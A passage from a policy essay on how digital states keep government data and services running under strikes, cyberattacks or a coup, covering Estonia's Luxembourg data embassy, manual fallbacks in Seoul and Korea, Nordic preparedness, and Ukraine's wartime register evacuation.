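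Commercial clouds have more computers in more places, but a treaty doesn't automatically cover them. Patrick Houtsch, the director of Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews that a public cloud could not have given Estonia the same assurance about where its data were and who could reach them. In the OECD case study, public clouds were expected to make services more available but confidentiality harder to protect. Riigikontroll found that agencies had no common criteria for choosing between the data embassy and a commercial provider.

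Monaco also has a data embassy in Luxembourg. It signed its agreement in July 2021 and keeps a "digital twin" of its government cloud at Bissen, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so it can't fit two data centres the recommended 120 kilometres apart within its borders. The website calls such sites the "sovereign territory" of the country that owns the data, but Estonia's agreement makes its room inviolable without making it Estonian territory.

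In November 2026, Britain and Norway announced that they might host data embassies for each other.

### When an attacker chooses which buildings fail

How far away a state keeps copies of its data became more important on 1 March 2026, when strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes took two of the three zones in one of the company's cloud regions offline.

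A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area. The operator divides it into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, far enough apart that one fire or flood shouldn't reach two of them. They are still close enough to keep live copies of each other's data with little delay. Customers who spread a service over three zones can therefore expect it to survive the loss of one.

That expectation depends on accidents being independent. If each of the three zones has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. Adding a 1% chance that an attack on the region destroys two zones raises the total to about 1.03%, more than 30 times as high, and stronger fire doors would hardly reduce it. Such an attack is a common-mode failure, which separate power supplies can't prevent. Losing two zones can also stop services whose data survive in the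 third, because software that needs two sites to agree can't continue with one.

A Gulf government that kept its backup copy in the neighbouring country would have had little protection that day, since the strikes hit data centres in both countries. A copy in Europe would have been safer from the strikes, but the host country could search or seize it unless the two states had agreed on immunity. The Emirates' plan to run most of its AI agents on government infrastructure doesn't protect against such strikes unless some of that infrastructure is far away.

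According to Cerulus and O'Regan, governments used to think it safest to keep their data and servers at home, but those most exposed to war are reconsidering. Ukraine moved state data to foreign clouds after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In October 2026, Ukraine struck three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex.

### A live copy of a false register

A live copy abroad doesn't protect against a usurper who changes the registers instead of destroying them, because his changes would be copied too. If he deletes 500 opponents from the population register in Tallinn, they disappear from the copy in Luxembourg seconds later.

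Recovering from that requires dated snapshots, which are copies of the register as it stood at a particular moment. The storage must also stop administrators in the capital from deleting them early. The old quarterly backups were nearly useless for keeping services running, but nobody in Tallinn could alter a copy in an embassy safe by typing a command, as they could with a live copy.

Published fingerprints of the kind used in tamper-evident logs would let outsiders check that a snapshot hadn't changed since its date. e-Estonia says the data embassy uses KSI Blockchain for security, and the OECD case study mentions blockchain as a way to protect the data's integrity. As with the logs, a matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the entries were lawful.

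Restoring an old snapshot would also erase the legitimate changes made since it was taken. If a usurper held power for 60 days, the land register in the earlier example would contain 60,000 new changes. Perhaps 200 of them would be thefts from his opponents and the rest honest sales. Comparing the register with the snapshot would produce a list of the changes, but someone would still have to separate the thefts from the sales. International law already makes a similar distinction for civil records. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's continued rule over Namibia was illegal, but that this did not invalidate registrations of births, deaths and marriages there.

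### Who can unlock the copy

An encrypted copy is useful only to people with the key. If the only key is in a ministry in Tallinn, a usurper who seizes the ministry can read the copy, but the government in exile can't. If an ambassador has a second key, the government in exile and everyone whose data are in the registers depend on the ambassador's loyalty.

The state could instead divide the key. In a method called secret sharing, a computer hides the key, *s*, in the equation of a curve:

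*f(x) = s + ax + bx²*

It picks *a* and *b* at random and gives each of five people one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key *s*. Each possible key gives a different curve through the same two points, so two people together learn nothing about the key.

The five might be the prime minister, the president, the speaker of parliament, the chief justice and an ambassador. Because three is more than half of five, two rival camps can't both unlock the copy unless somebody gives the same share to both. But both might have too few shares, for example if two holders are in prison, one is dead and the other two are abroad. A usurper might also collect three shares by threats, as the Bolsheviks collected the keys to the State Bank's cash office.

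Dividing the key works best for stored snapshots. A site that runs services needs its keys loaded all the time, so anyone who can log in as its administrator can use the data without assembling the shares of the key. Someone must also have the authority to order the switch to the foreign site. If only the minister in Tallinn has it, capturing the minister may be enough to prevent the switch.

### Two governments ask Luxembourg for access

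Suppose plotters seize the ministries in Tallinn, and the lawful prime minister escapes to Helsinki. The plotters' foreign minister sends Luxembourg a note naming a new authorised representative for the data embassy, but the prime minister insists that the old one is still in office. Both representatives then go to the data centre and ask to be let in.

The agreement requires Luxembourg to admit "the authorised representative of the Republic of Estonia", whom Estonia names through diplomatic channels. The note from Tallinn came through the usual channel, but it is valid only if its sender acts for Estonia, and the agreement doesn't specify how to decide that. If Estonia's ambassador stays loyal to the prime minister, Luxembourg will receive conflicting answers through diplomatic channels about who represents Estonia.

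Luxembourg could not take the servers into safekeeping on its own, because its officials need the representative's approval to enter. There is an exception for emergencies such as fires and other dangers to safety, but applying it to a coup in another country would be a strained reading. Luxembourg does have a duty to protect the room from intruders, which gives it a reason to keep out anyone whose authority it doubts. It could also object that falsifying registers violates the agreement, which forbids uses incompatible with the site's purpose. However, the agreement doesn't provide a penalty for this or authorize Luxembourg to disconnect the site.

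Arbitration would be slow and might not start at all. The agreement's three-member tribunal hears only disputes between Luxembourg and Estonia, so rival Estonian governments couldn't use it against each other. Each state has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and both Estonian governments would claim the right to choose Estonia's. After three months, either state could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments.

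One clause covers a similar situation. If nobody can identify Estonia's representative, Luxembourg must protect the data as it protects its own archives, and hand them over only to a "legal representative" of Estonia. But this clause applies only after the agreement has ended, and ending it takes 24 months' notice. Luxembourg could sensibly argue that the same principle should apply sooner, though the plotters could answer that the drafters limited the clause on purpose.

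Luxembourg would probably admit the representative of whichever government it recognized. British courts took a similar approach when two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank claimed its gold at the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges had to accept the British government's recognition of Juan Guaidó as interim president, although Nicolás Maduro controlled the country. Recognition has also helped Estonia before, when the United States refused to recognize the Soviet annexation of 1940 and kept dealing with Estonian diplomats until the country regained its independence in 1991.

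Those disputes lasted years, but the plotters' administrators might need only minutes to change or delete the data in Luxembourg. If their logins still work, they can do it from Tallinn while the two representatives wait outside. To prevent this, the prime minister's people would have to cut the connection first. If Luxembourg cut it for them before deciding whom to recognize, it might break the agreement, because it has promised not to restrict the site's communications.

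Luxembourg would find a foreign occupation of Estonia easier to handle than a self-coup, because as a NATO ally it would almost certainly keep recognizing the government in exile. After a self-coup, the leader would still be in office and the representative on file would be his. Foreign governments usually keep dealing with a sitting leader, even one who has ignored his own courts. The opposition might not have standing even to ask to see an old snapshot of the data.

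The two countries can amend the agreement in writing at any time. They could agree, for instance, that if two people claim to represent Estonia, Luxembourg will disconnect the site from Tallinn, preserve the snapshots and admit nobody for 30 days. That would keep plotters from rewriting the copy. But if the site were running the exiled government's services, the plotters could shut it down just by sending a rival representative to claim it.

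## Keeping the ability to work by hand

Manual fallback is the ability to carry out a state function on paper or by hand when its systems are down. Governments keep it mainly for fires and cyberattacks, but it also matters in a seizure of power. If plotters shut down both the ministries' servers and the copies abroad, a pension office can keep paying people only if its staff can work without those systems. Officials who can do so can also switch off a system themselves without stopping the work.

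### What manual work needs, and how offices lose it

The clerks first need a recent list of who receives how much, on paper or on a computer that works without a network. A planning paper from the Copenhagen city council suggests that schools and childcare centres print class, absence and contact lists in advance, along with the names of other adults who may collect a child in an emergency. Printing is cheap, but a list starts going out of date the same day, and an office whose system hasn't failed for years has little reason to print a new one.

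The clerks also need paper forms that the law recognizes. A paper form could record the sale of an Estonian flat but wouldn't prove it, because only the digital land register counts as evidence. Legislators who end the legal force of paper may not notice that they are also removing the option of working by hand.

Skills disappear as experienced staff leave. Seoul's city government extended electronic documents to all its departments in 1999. If 8% of the staff have left every year since, only about a tenth of the 1999 staff remain (0.92²⁷). In February 2026, about 19,000 city officials spent three days practising without their internal portal and work management system, according to The Korea Times' *After data center fire, Seoul officials go back to basics* (2026). Eom Seo-hee, a 30-year-old official in the information systems division, said she had never seen handwritten paperwork. With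 the city's new manual, the paperwork took her less time than she expected. But she received the documents by email, printed them, filled them in, scanned them and emailed them back, so the drill didn't prepare her for losing email.

People also need a backup way to prove who they are. In *Disruptions in payment systems*, a page on Suomi.fi, the Finnish government advises residents to activate a mobile certificate or a citizen certificate in addition to their usual online identification. This helps if one login service fails, but all these methods are digital. In a wider outage, a clerk has to check a photo card, and fewer people will carry one as identity cards move onto phones.

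Finally, staff have to enter the paper records once the system is back. Suppose an office receives 1,000 forms a day and its system is down for 20 working days, leaving a backlog of 20,000 forms. If staff can then enter 1,250 forms a day, 1,000 of those will be new, so clearing the backlog takes 80 working days. Plans can easily leave this step out because the problem appears only after the emergency, but Seoul's manual includes rules for numbering paper documents, logging them and re-entering them later.

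### South Korea's month without its disease reporting system

The fire in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 shut down the system that South Korean doctors and laboratories use to report infectious diseases. Doctors must report Class 1 diseases, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers, immediately, and Class 2 and 3 diseases within 24 hours. Selected hospitals and clinics report Class 4 diseases, such as influenza, within a week.

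The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency began with the most urgent reports, turning its public information hotline, 1339, into an emergency line for Class 1 cases within a few hours. Class 2 and 3 cases were too numerous for a hotline, so hospitals phoned or faxed their local health centres, whose staff typed the essential facts into an online form. The agency built the form within a day using Naver Forms, a commercial service. Analysts checked the entries in a central spreadsheet, and regional offices phoned the health centres about unclear ones. For Class 4 diseases, hospitals and clinics uploaded a standard spreadsheet every week through Google Forms.

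The official system came back on 28 October, after 32 days. Local health centres then had until 18 November to enter all the official notifications from the outage.

The agency's staff compared the two sets of figures for 21 diseases. The temporary forms recorded 3,913 cases and the restored system 4,098, so the forms missed about 4.5%. Most of the difference was in chickenpox and hepatitis C, probably because laboratories confirmed more cases later. The staff also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals, but the small gap in the totals is more convincing, because the correlation would have been 1 even if the forms had missed half the cases of every disease. Nobody measured how much longer individual reports took to arrive, or whether the delay harmed anyone.

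The staff concluded that the country should spread its backup equipment over several regions, finish its disaster recovery system and test it regularly, and hold regular drills. They also credited good coordination between agencies.

The case is encouraging because ordinary staff replaced a national system in a day. But they used very little paper and relied instead on telephones, the internet and two private companies, all of which could have failed in a wider outage. Their task was also easy, because counting cases doesn't require checking a patient's entitlement or sending money, and the temporary forms didn't collect names.

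### What countries require and what they test

Britain mostly relies on advice. In October 2025 Richard Horne, head of the cyber agency NCSC, said that "every organisation" should plan for operating without technology (Griffin, 2025, *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*). The NCSC had counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents, up from 89 the year before (BBC, *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*). It also recommended keeping physical copies of incident response plans (SC Media UK). Staff can use a printed plan to see whom to call when computers fail, but they also need printed forms and lists to do their jobs.

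In 2026 the NCSC published *Disruptive cyber attacks*, guidance on preparing for attacks and recovering from them. One commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* argued that realistic simulations are more useful than discussions around a table.

Danish law requires every ministry to prepare for crises, according to *Beretning om ministeriernes beredskab til håndtering af kriser*, a report by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office. In a separate review, Rigsrevisionen (2026) checked seven authorities that run critical systems, including the population and business registers. Each should have an emergency plan for continuing its critical tasks during an outage. Only one had adequately tested its plan when the auditors first reported in 2023, but five had by November 2025. Another said it had run a test but could not document it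 properly, and the last still had no plan. Only three of the seven had adequately tested whether they could rebuild their systems.

In her letter *The role of municipalities in crisis and war* (2026), Norway's justice minister reminded municipalities of their legal duty to prepare for serious crises and war. She asked them to keep services as close to normal as possible and recommended a discussion-based national exercise. The letter doesn't mention paper procedures.

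Sweden has gone further with payments. Its central bank, the Riksbank, must ensure that the public can pay during crises, according to *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden*. Since 1 July 2026, many Swedes have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a data outage of up to seven days. The customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the chip approves the purchase up to a limit. The terminal stores the payment and sends it once the connection returns, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. The system depends on an agreement that seven card issuers had signed by July. In *Offline card payments* (2026), the Riksbank urges others to join.

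Since the same day, Swedish law has generally required food shops and chemists to accept cash at staffed checkouts, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. A government inquiry had also proposed letting people pay public charges, including passport and healthcare fees, in cash, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025). But parliament only asked the government to investigate extending the duty to accept cash to some public services.

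Finland has a statutory emergency account system that can take over a failed bank's accounts, so that customers can still make transfers, use debit cards and withdraw cash. Salaries and benefits might still arrive a few days late, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments*. The system works only if banks regularly report their customers' account and card details to the Financial Stability Authority, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*. This reporting puts many banks' customer data in one public authority, which a usurper could take over.

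Finland's financial industry prefers agreements to legislation for offline card payments. Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025) criticizes Estonia for using legislation, because a law can't reach every company in an international payment chain. The criticism is fair, but Finance Finland represents companies that would bear some of the cost of a legal duty. An agreement also can't bind a bank that doesn't sign it.

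Some countries have returned to paper ballots. The Netherlands stopped using voting computers after campaigners showed in 2006 that they were vulnerable to tampering. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court rejected the machines used in the 2005 federal election, ruling that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. Estonia offers paper ballots alongside internet voting.

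| Measure | Binding? | How the country tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: plans on paper | No | Each organization decides |
| Denmark: crisis plans | Yes, for ministries | Five of seven audited authorities had tested emergency plans adequately |
| Norway: municipal preparedness | Yes | Discussion exercise |
| Sweden: offline card payments | Only on companies that signed | The Riksbank's announcement mentions no national drill |
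| Sweden: cash for food and medicine | Yes, with exceptions | Customers use it every day |
| Finland: emergency accounts | Yes | The Bank of Finland's description mentions no drill |
| Seoul: paper manual | City's own rules | Three-day drill with about 19,000 officials |
| Netherlands: paper ballots | Yes | Every election |

Cash and paper ballots are the most reliable of these because people use them even when nothing has gone wrong. A country that votes on paper tests its polling staff's ability to count by hand at every election, so it doesn't need separate drills. Polling staff also need a printed list of voters, because a usurper who controls the electronic list could use it to turn people away.

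### Disconnecting a captured system

Officials in Berlin and Petrograd resisted by stopping work, which also hurt the public. Officials who can work by hand can refuse a usurper's orders and still serve people. Suppose a usurper seizes the national pension system and uses it to cut off payments to a rebellious city. The city's pension office could disconnect from the system and pay everyone on last month's printed list. More officials would probably refuse orders if doing so didn't leave pensioners without food.

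The office still needs money. A bank has to accept the paper list, and if the central bank obeys the usurper, the city's cash will eventually run out. Offline card payments would not help much if he froze his opponents' accounts, because these payments work only when the connection is down, and he would keep it running.

The ability to work by hand can also help the usurper. If the ten engineers who run the pension system refuse to work for him, he can order clerks to pay people by hand, and the engineers lose much of their leverage.

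Staff may not realize that someone has captured a pension system, because it goes on paying nearly everyone correctly. Printed lists can also help staff detect this. Suppose the usurper deletes 500 of the city's 40,000 pensioners. A clerk who looks up 300 random names from last month's printed list in the current register has about a 98% chance of finding at least one deletion (1 − 0.9875³⁰⁰). Some people will be missing because they have died, so the clerk has to call or visit to check. The check fails if the register was already false when the list was printed.

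Officials who discover the capture need a lawful reason to disconnect. They can usually find one easily during a cyberattack. A US agency ordered other agencies to switch off Orion, and Costa Rica's social security fund shut down its own systems. In a coup, the usurper may control the agency that gives such orders. An official who disconnects without permission could be dismissed or prosecuted, and a usurper might use emergency powers like Estonia's to order the office to reconnect at once.

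A law could instead allow the head of any office to disconnect for 72 hours, provided that the office preserves its data, continues its essential work by hand and tells a court why. It would then have to reconnect unless a judge extended the period. The law could list specific grounds, such as:

- the system's log no longer matches a fingerprint deposited abroad
- somebody has changed staff permissions without the required approvals
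- nobody can confirm an unusual order by speaking to the person who supposedly gave it.

None of these requires an official to decide whether a coup is happening, or to wait and see what colleagues decide.

Officials who dislike an elected minister could use such a right to obstruct lawful policies, which is why it needs the time limit and the judge. It would offer less protection against a leader who has filled the courts with loyalists, since those judges would order the office to reconnect. A three-day delay could matter in a sudden coup like Kapp's, which lasted only four days, but would hardly slow a leader who takes power over several years.

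### Cost, forgery and work that people can't do by hand

Practising takes a lot of time. If all 19,000 officials in Seoul had done nothing else for three days, the drill would have used 57,000 working days, or about 260 years of one person's work. The actual total was lower because they were also handling ordinary business. A smaller office could practise one procedure for a morning and still learn whether the forms it needs exist.

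Paper is also easier to forge than a digital signature, and forgeries are harder to catch in an emergency, when clerks can't look up records. Payment companies face the same problem and limit their losses by capping the amount a chip can approve offline. Even a low cap can be useful. Finance Finland cites a minimum budget of about €100 a week for food, health and transport for a single woman in the Helsinki region. A pension office could pay people no more than they received last month and accept no new claims or bank details until its system returned. Forgers would then have much less to gain, but people who had just retired would have to wait.

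Some work can't practically be done by hand. If clerks had answered X-Road's 133 million queries in July 2020 by telephone, at five minutes each, Estonia would have needed about 69,000 of them working full-time. Most of those queries could probably wait in an emergency, but the government would need to decide beforehand which ones couldn't. Decisions that AI agents have taken over may be just as hard to make by hand, because a written manual is a poor substitute for experienced officials.

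Governments should therefore start with services that people can't go a week without and that clerks can still provide from a list. Emergency health care and the payment of existing pensions, benefits and public wages are obvious choices. In *Vilken betydelse har statliga ersättningar och löner för hushållens inkomster* (2026), Sweden's social insurance agency examines what would happen to household incomes if the state could make none of these payments, and notes that they go to a large share of households.

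Courts and elections should be among the first services prepared to work by hand if the danger is a usurper, though they are less urgent in a flood. Judges need paper files, printed contact details and an agreed way to deliver a ruling, or they can't confirm that an office was right to disconnect. Election officials need printed ballots and voter lists.

Land and company registers can be the last to get a manual fallback, because officials can suspend changes to them for a few weeks. The suspension would delay honest buyers, but it would also prevent a usurper's friends from using the emergency to register other people's property as their own.

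## Ukraine's digital state under invasion

Ukraine is the hardest test so far of a digital state facing an enemy that wanted to rule it, because Russia sent its army towards Kyiv to replace the government. The justice ministry closed the country's property register when Russia invaded in February 2022, and attackers disabled it in December 2024.

### The state in a smartphone

Diia is the Ukrainian government's app and website for official documents and services. At the end of 2021 the app had more than 12 million users, up from 2.5 million a year earlier, according to Ukrinform's *Number of Diia app users has grown almost five-fold over year*. Users could keep nine kinds of document on their phones and use 15 services. A ministry official told Media Center Ukraine (2023) that Ukraine had entered the war with 15.5 to 16 million users. Either figure is a large share of Ukraine's population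 of about 40 million.

Diia doesn't store the documents. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said in Axios' *Ukrainians use the same app to file taxes and track Russian troops* (2023) that the data stay in separate registers. Agencies exchange data through Trembita, which Estonian specialists helped build on the model of X-Road. An attacker could disable Diia without damaging the registers, but disabling a register would also disable the parts of Diia that need it.

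On the night of 14 January 2022, attackers struck more than 70 state websites and got into ten of them, according to the SSU, Ukraine's security service. Officials switched off several other systems as a precaution, including Diia's website. The app kept working, the Kyiv Independent reported in *Major cyberattack hits Ukrainian government websites*. Nearly all the sites were back by the end of the weekend, according to Zero Day's *What We Know and Don’t Know about the Cyberattacks Against Ukraine*. The SSU found that the affected agencies used products from the same software developer, according to its report *95% of government websites affected by cyber attack restored*.

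In mid-February, floods of traffic blocked the websites of the defence ministry and two large banks. On 23 February, hours before Russian troops crossed the border, attackers released software that erases hard disks. By June, Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) had counted 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies targeted in waves of destructive attacks.

Victor Zhora, a senior official at the state cybersecurity agency, had feared that Russia had a "red button" for shutting down everything digital in Ukraine. He expected a sophisticated attack from inside the networks until it became clear that none was coming. "The expectations of Russian cyber power were overstated," he says in AFCEA's *Ukraine*.

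### Getting the data out

According to Microsoft, Ukraine's government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings a week before the invasion. The law required this arrangement, which made the servers easy targets. Officials had already begun moving some of them to safer parts of the country. On 23 February they spent three or four hours drafting a rule that would let agencies send encrypted backups abroad.

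On 1 March a cruise missile hit a data centre. Officials put servers in containers on trucks, which were harder to hit and could leave quickly if Russian troops came near.

The law to which Amazon and Microsoft both trace the move abroad, passed on 17 February 2022, took effect only on 16 September, according to the digital ministry's *Аналіз регуляторного впливу до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*. A government resolution of 12 March temporarily allowed ministries to use foreign data centres. Three days later parliament passed a fuller law, *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України щодо забезпечення функціонування інформаційно-комунікаційних систем*. It let agencies run registers abroad until six months after martial law ends, and required them to make encrypted copies that could go to Ukrainian embassies. Its official text lists 30 June as the earliest publication date,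 which would put it in force on 1 July.

Some of the copying therefore probably started before any of these rules applied. That was sensible with tanks approaching Kyiv, but a usurper would also benefit from officials who act before the law authorizes it.

On the day of the invasion, a Thursday, Amazon's staff discussed with Ukrainian officials how to protect the country's data. By early Sunday, rugged storage devices had reached Ukraine through Poland, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*. Engineers used the devices because the internet was too slow for this much data. In about four months they moved more than ten petabytes from 42 government authorities, as well as universities and companies. The same transfer would have taken two and a half years over a line carrying one gigabit a second.

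Microsoft says it helped move many of the central government's most important systems within ten weeks. It committed $107 million of free services, which reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Ukraine also kept some data in a private cloud in Poland, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Amid Russian invasion, Ukrainian government moves data to Poland*. By June, officials had moved, or were discussing moving, about 150 registers or backups abroad, according to a press report reposted by War News Updates (2022).

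A deputy digital minister said that when missiles damaged a government data centre early in the war, its data were already in another country. If he meant the strike of 1 March, officials had moved the data shortly before it.

The evacuation wasn't complete. Some systems depended so closely on particular machines that engineers could neither copy them to a cloud nor move the machines. Officials switched these systems off to protect the data, and many stayed off for months. An attacker who had caused the same loss of services would have counted it as a success.

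Microsoft says that using the cloud limited the damage from missiles and cyberattacks. Microsoft sells cloud services, as does Amazon, and nobody seems to have compared the systems moved to the cloud with those left on local servers. Still, servers in a bombed building probably would not have done better.

The copies helped people as well as ministries. Poland, where most refugees went, accepted Ukraine's digital identity cards, and people who had lost their papers could get replacements from the registers. Property records matter because invaders have often "parceled out the land to their chums", Amazon's Liam Maxwell said in the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022).

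### The register attack of December 2024

On 19 December 2024, attackers hit nearly 60 national databases, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Ukraine war*. The justice ministry was responsible for the databases, and a single state-owned company, National Information Systems, ran them. Ukrainian officials suspect Russian military intelligence.

People could not sell or mortgage property. Officials went back to recording births, marriages and deaths on paper, as The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* describes. Diia lost the services that needed these registers, and for a time employers could not use it to exempt essential staff from military service.

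Notaries continued some of their work without the registers. After the notarial registers were restored, notaries had five working days to enter everything they had done offline, according to Kryzhnyi (2024), in *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack*. People could still make wills and grant powers of attorney, but with less protection, because an offline notary can't check whether someone has already revoked a power of attorney. Property sales had to wait because a buyer becomes the owner only when the sale is registered.

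Experts first expected recovery to take one or two weeks. It took 32 days, in the order shown below.

| Date | What worked again |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | Powers of attorney, inheritance and special notarial forms |
| 4 January 2025 | Births, marriages and other civil records |
| 9 January | Companies and other organizations |
| 20 January | The remaining registers, including property |

Even then, notaries and registrars had to wait longer for access to the property register while staff updated it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025).

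The attackers claimed to have destroyed everything they reached, including backups on servers in Poland. According to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*, Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister, said no data had been lost. The attackers must have exaggerated, because the ministry still had something to restore the registers from. The minister's claim is harder to check, since officials have published no detailed account of the attack. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, told owners to check their entries and keep their title documents ready, because a missing or wrong entry could be restored from them.

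Fedorov described Diia as keeping its data in separate registers, which made the system sound more divided than it was. Nearly 60 registers shared a ministry and an operator, so one attack stopped them all. The foreign backups had a similar weakness if the attackers really reached them. Storing a copy in Poland protects it from missiles aimed at Kyiv, but not from an intruder who can log in to it.

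The ministry ended its cooperation with National Information Systems, and investigators opened a criminal case. In April 2025 Ukraine's cybersecurity coordination centre decided that state bodies must keep backups inside Ukraine, even if they also keep them abroad (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine’s Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). The same meeting backed a single state infrastructure for processing and storing data. That could raise the standard of protection everywhere, but it would also extend the arrangement that had just failed by putting more of the state under one operator.

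### Missiles, forged entries and reforms up to 2026

A cyberattack on the state railway in March 2025 stopped online ticket sales, but the trains kept running. Another attack in June 2026 caused malfunctions at the postal service, which gave few details, according to *Ukraine’s State-Run Postal Service Ukrposhta Hacked Overnight* (Chiu, 2026).

In September 2026 Russia began hitting Kyiv's data centres much more often. Drone strikes on 23 September disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). They also affected court services (CircleID, *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv*). Russia said the centres served Ukraine's military and intelligence agencies. Ukraine's foreign minister answered that people need the internet for warnings of incoming missiles.

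Two strikes that week show the value of backup sites. On 25 September Russia damaged a data centre belonging to Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day a strike forced a Cosmonova data centre to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

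The prime minister said Russia had damaged about ten Kyiv data centres in September. His government set aside 518.3 million hryvnias (roughly $12 million) for backup state systems and told every central agency to form a cybersecurity team, according to h.ua's *Уряд посилив кіберзахист органів виконавчої влади після атак на дата-центри* (2026). The government was still paying for backups in the fifth year of the war, which suggests that the 2022 evacuation left a lot undone.

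Deputy digital minister Vitalii Balashov described the plan as "underground, abroad, into the cloud" in InternetUA's *Під землю, за кордон, у хмару* (2026). Some services now have three copies with Ukrainian and foreign providers. He also pointed out that a city service far from the capital may run on a server in Kyiv, so a strike on Kyiv can stop it.

In 2022 parliament told agencies to return their registers to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. Rules adopted in February 2025 let them stay abroad, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads an alliance for digital sovereignty, supports keeping a reserve abroad but warns that moving all critical data there could cause Ukraine to lose control of it (Мельник, 2026, *Які ризики має перенесення держсервісів за кордон через атаки РФ на дата-центри*).

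A draft plan from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, is meant to satisfy both sides by using several providers and a "sovereign" segment for sensitive data. A central "cloud broker" would sign the contracts for the most critical systems itself. Ukraine would then depend less on any one company and more on whoever controls the broker.

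Attackers have also used AI. The prime minister said every state institution must be ready to repel AI-assisted attacks, and h.ua reports that Russian hackers increasingly use AI. The known effects of these attacks are still disruption and spying.

In October 2026 Ukraine's national response team warned that a group it calls UAC-0173 was instead trying to change entries in state registers, by targeting notaries, public service centres, military recruitment offices and clinics (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Хакери атакують фахівців із доступом до державних реєстрів*, 2026). A false entry could transfer someone's flat to another person or keep a man out of the army. This is command on a very small scale, closer to the old practice of raiding companies than to seizing the state.

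### How Russia governed the areas it occupied

Russia tried to command state functions in the territory it captured, starting by replacing local officials. On 11 March 2022, armed men led away Ivan Fedorov, the mayor of Melitopol, with a bag over his head. The next day, the occupiers presented a local councillor, Halyna Danylchenko, as his replacement. In April, they installed a new mayor and a new regional head in Kherson. These officials depended on Russian soldiers, and control of Ukrainian databases could not have made residents accept them.

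Russia then added residents to its own records. In May 2022 it offered fast-track Russian passports to people in the occupied parts of the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. A decree of April 2023 said that anyone in the occupied regions who had not taken Russian citizenship by July 2024 would count as a foreigner and could face deportation. Residents often needed a Russian passport to get a pension, a job or medical care. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister said that his officials had issued about 3.5 million passports.

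The occupiers also told owners to enter their homes in Russia's property register, and confiscated homes they listed as "ownerless". Many of the owners had fled. Ukraine's register still names them, so the same flat can have different owners in the Ukrainian and Russian records. The Russian record determines who lives there as long as Russian police control the area, but the Ukrainian record could be used to establish who gets the flat back or receives compensation.

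Ukraine kept its systems out of the occupiers' reach. The justice ministry closed its registers at the start of the invasion, then reopened them only to notaries and registrars on approved lists and cut off those working in occupied areas. The law of 15 March 2022 also bans agencies from keeping registers or backups in places where Ukrainian authorities can't exercise their powers. Soldiers who captured a registrar's office could not use its computers to change the national register.

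Paper records had no such protection. Russian forces took a large part of Kherson's regional archive before they withdrew from the city in November 2022. Those records were mainly historical, but the forces could have taken the only copy of a town's land register just as easily.

The occupiers could still hunt for opponents without the registers. Witnesses in several towns described soldiers who searched phones and carried lists of veterans, activists and officials. It is unclear how many of the names came from state records.

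Cutting off access hurt residents too. Ukrainian law treats documents issued by the occupiers as void, except as evidence of a birth or death. This exception is similar to what the International Court of Justice recommended for Namibia. Parents have still generally had to ask a Ukrainian court to confirm a birth in occupied territory before Ukraine would register it.

### An enemy outside the government

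Russia probably came closest to changing Ukraine's leadership by computer in May 2014, when hackers attacked the election commission during a presidential election. The National Security Archive's *Ukraine cyber chronology as of November 20 2022* (2022) lists the attack. Officials removed software that would have displayed a false winner, but Russian state television announced the false result anyway. Ukrainians had voted on paper, and hardly anyone in the country believed the announcement.

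In 2022 the government survived mainly because its army held Kyiv, but it also had to convince people that it was still there. On the second evening of the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself on a phone in a Kyiv street, with the prime minister and other leaders behind him. If Singh's account of coups is right, this video mattered a great deal. Sharing it required a working mobile network but no government registers.

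Ukraine received an unusually large amount of foreign help. In addition to the free cloud services it received, the United States had provided $83 million for cybersecurity since 2016 and pledged another $37 million, according to AFCEA. The help also came quickly because Ukraine's allies had no doubt about who governed the country. Amazon and Poland did not have to choose between rival governments, whereas Luxembourg might have to after a coup in Estonia.

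The war therefore shows that a digital state can survive an attack from outside, at least when it has an army, a lawful government and wealthy allies, but it offers little evidence about a seizure from within. The law of 15 March lets the cabinet decide who may use the copies abroad, and the justice ministry decides which notaries and registrars may use the registers at home. Someone who had taken over the cabinet would have gained both powers and could have cut off a rebellious city as Ukraine cut off the occupied towns.
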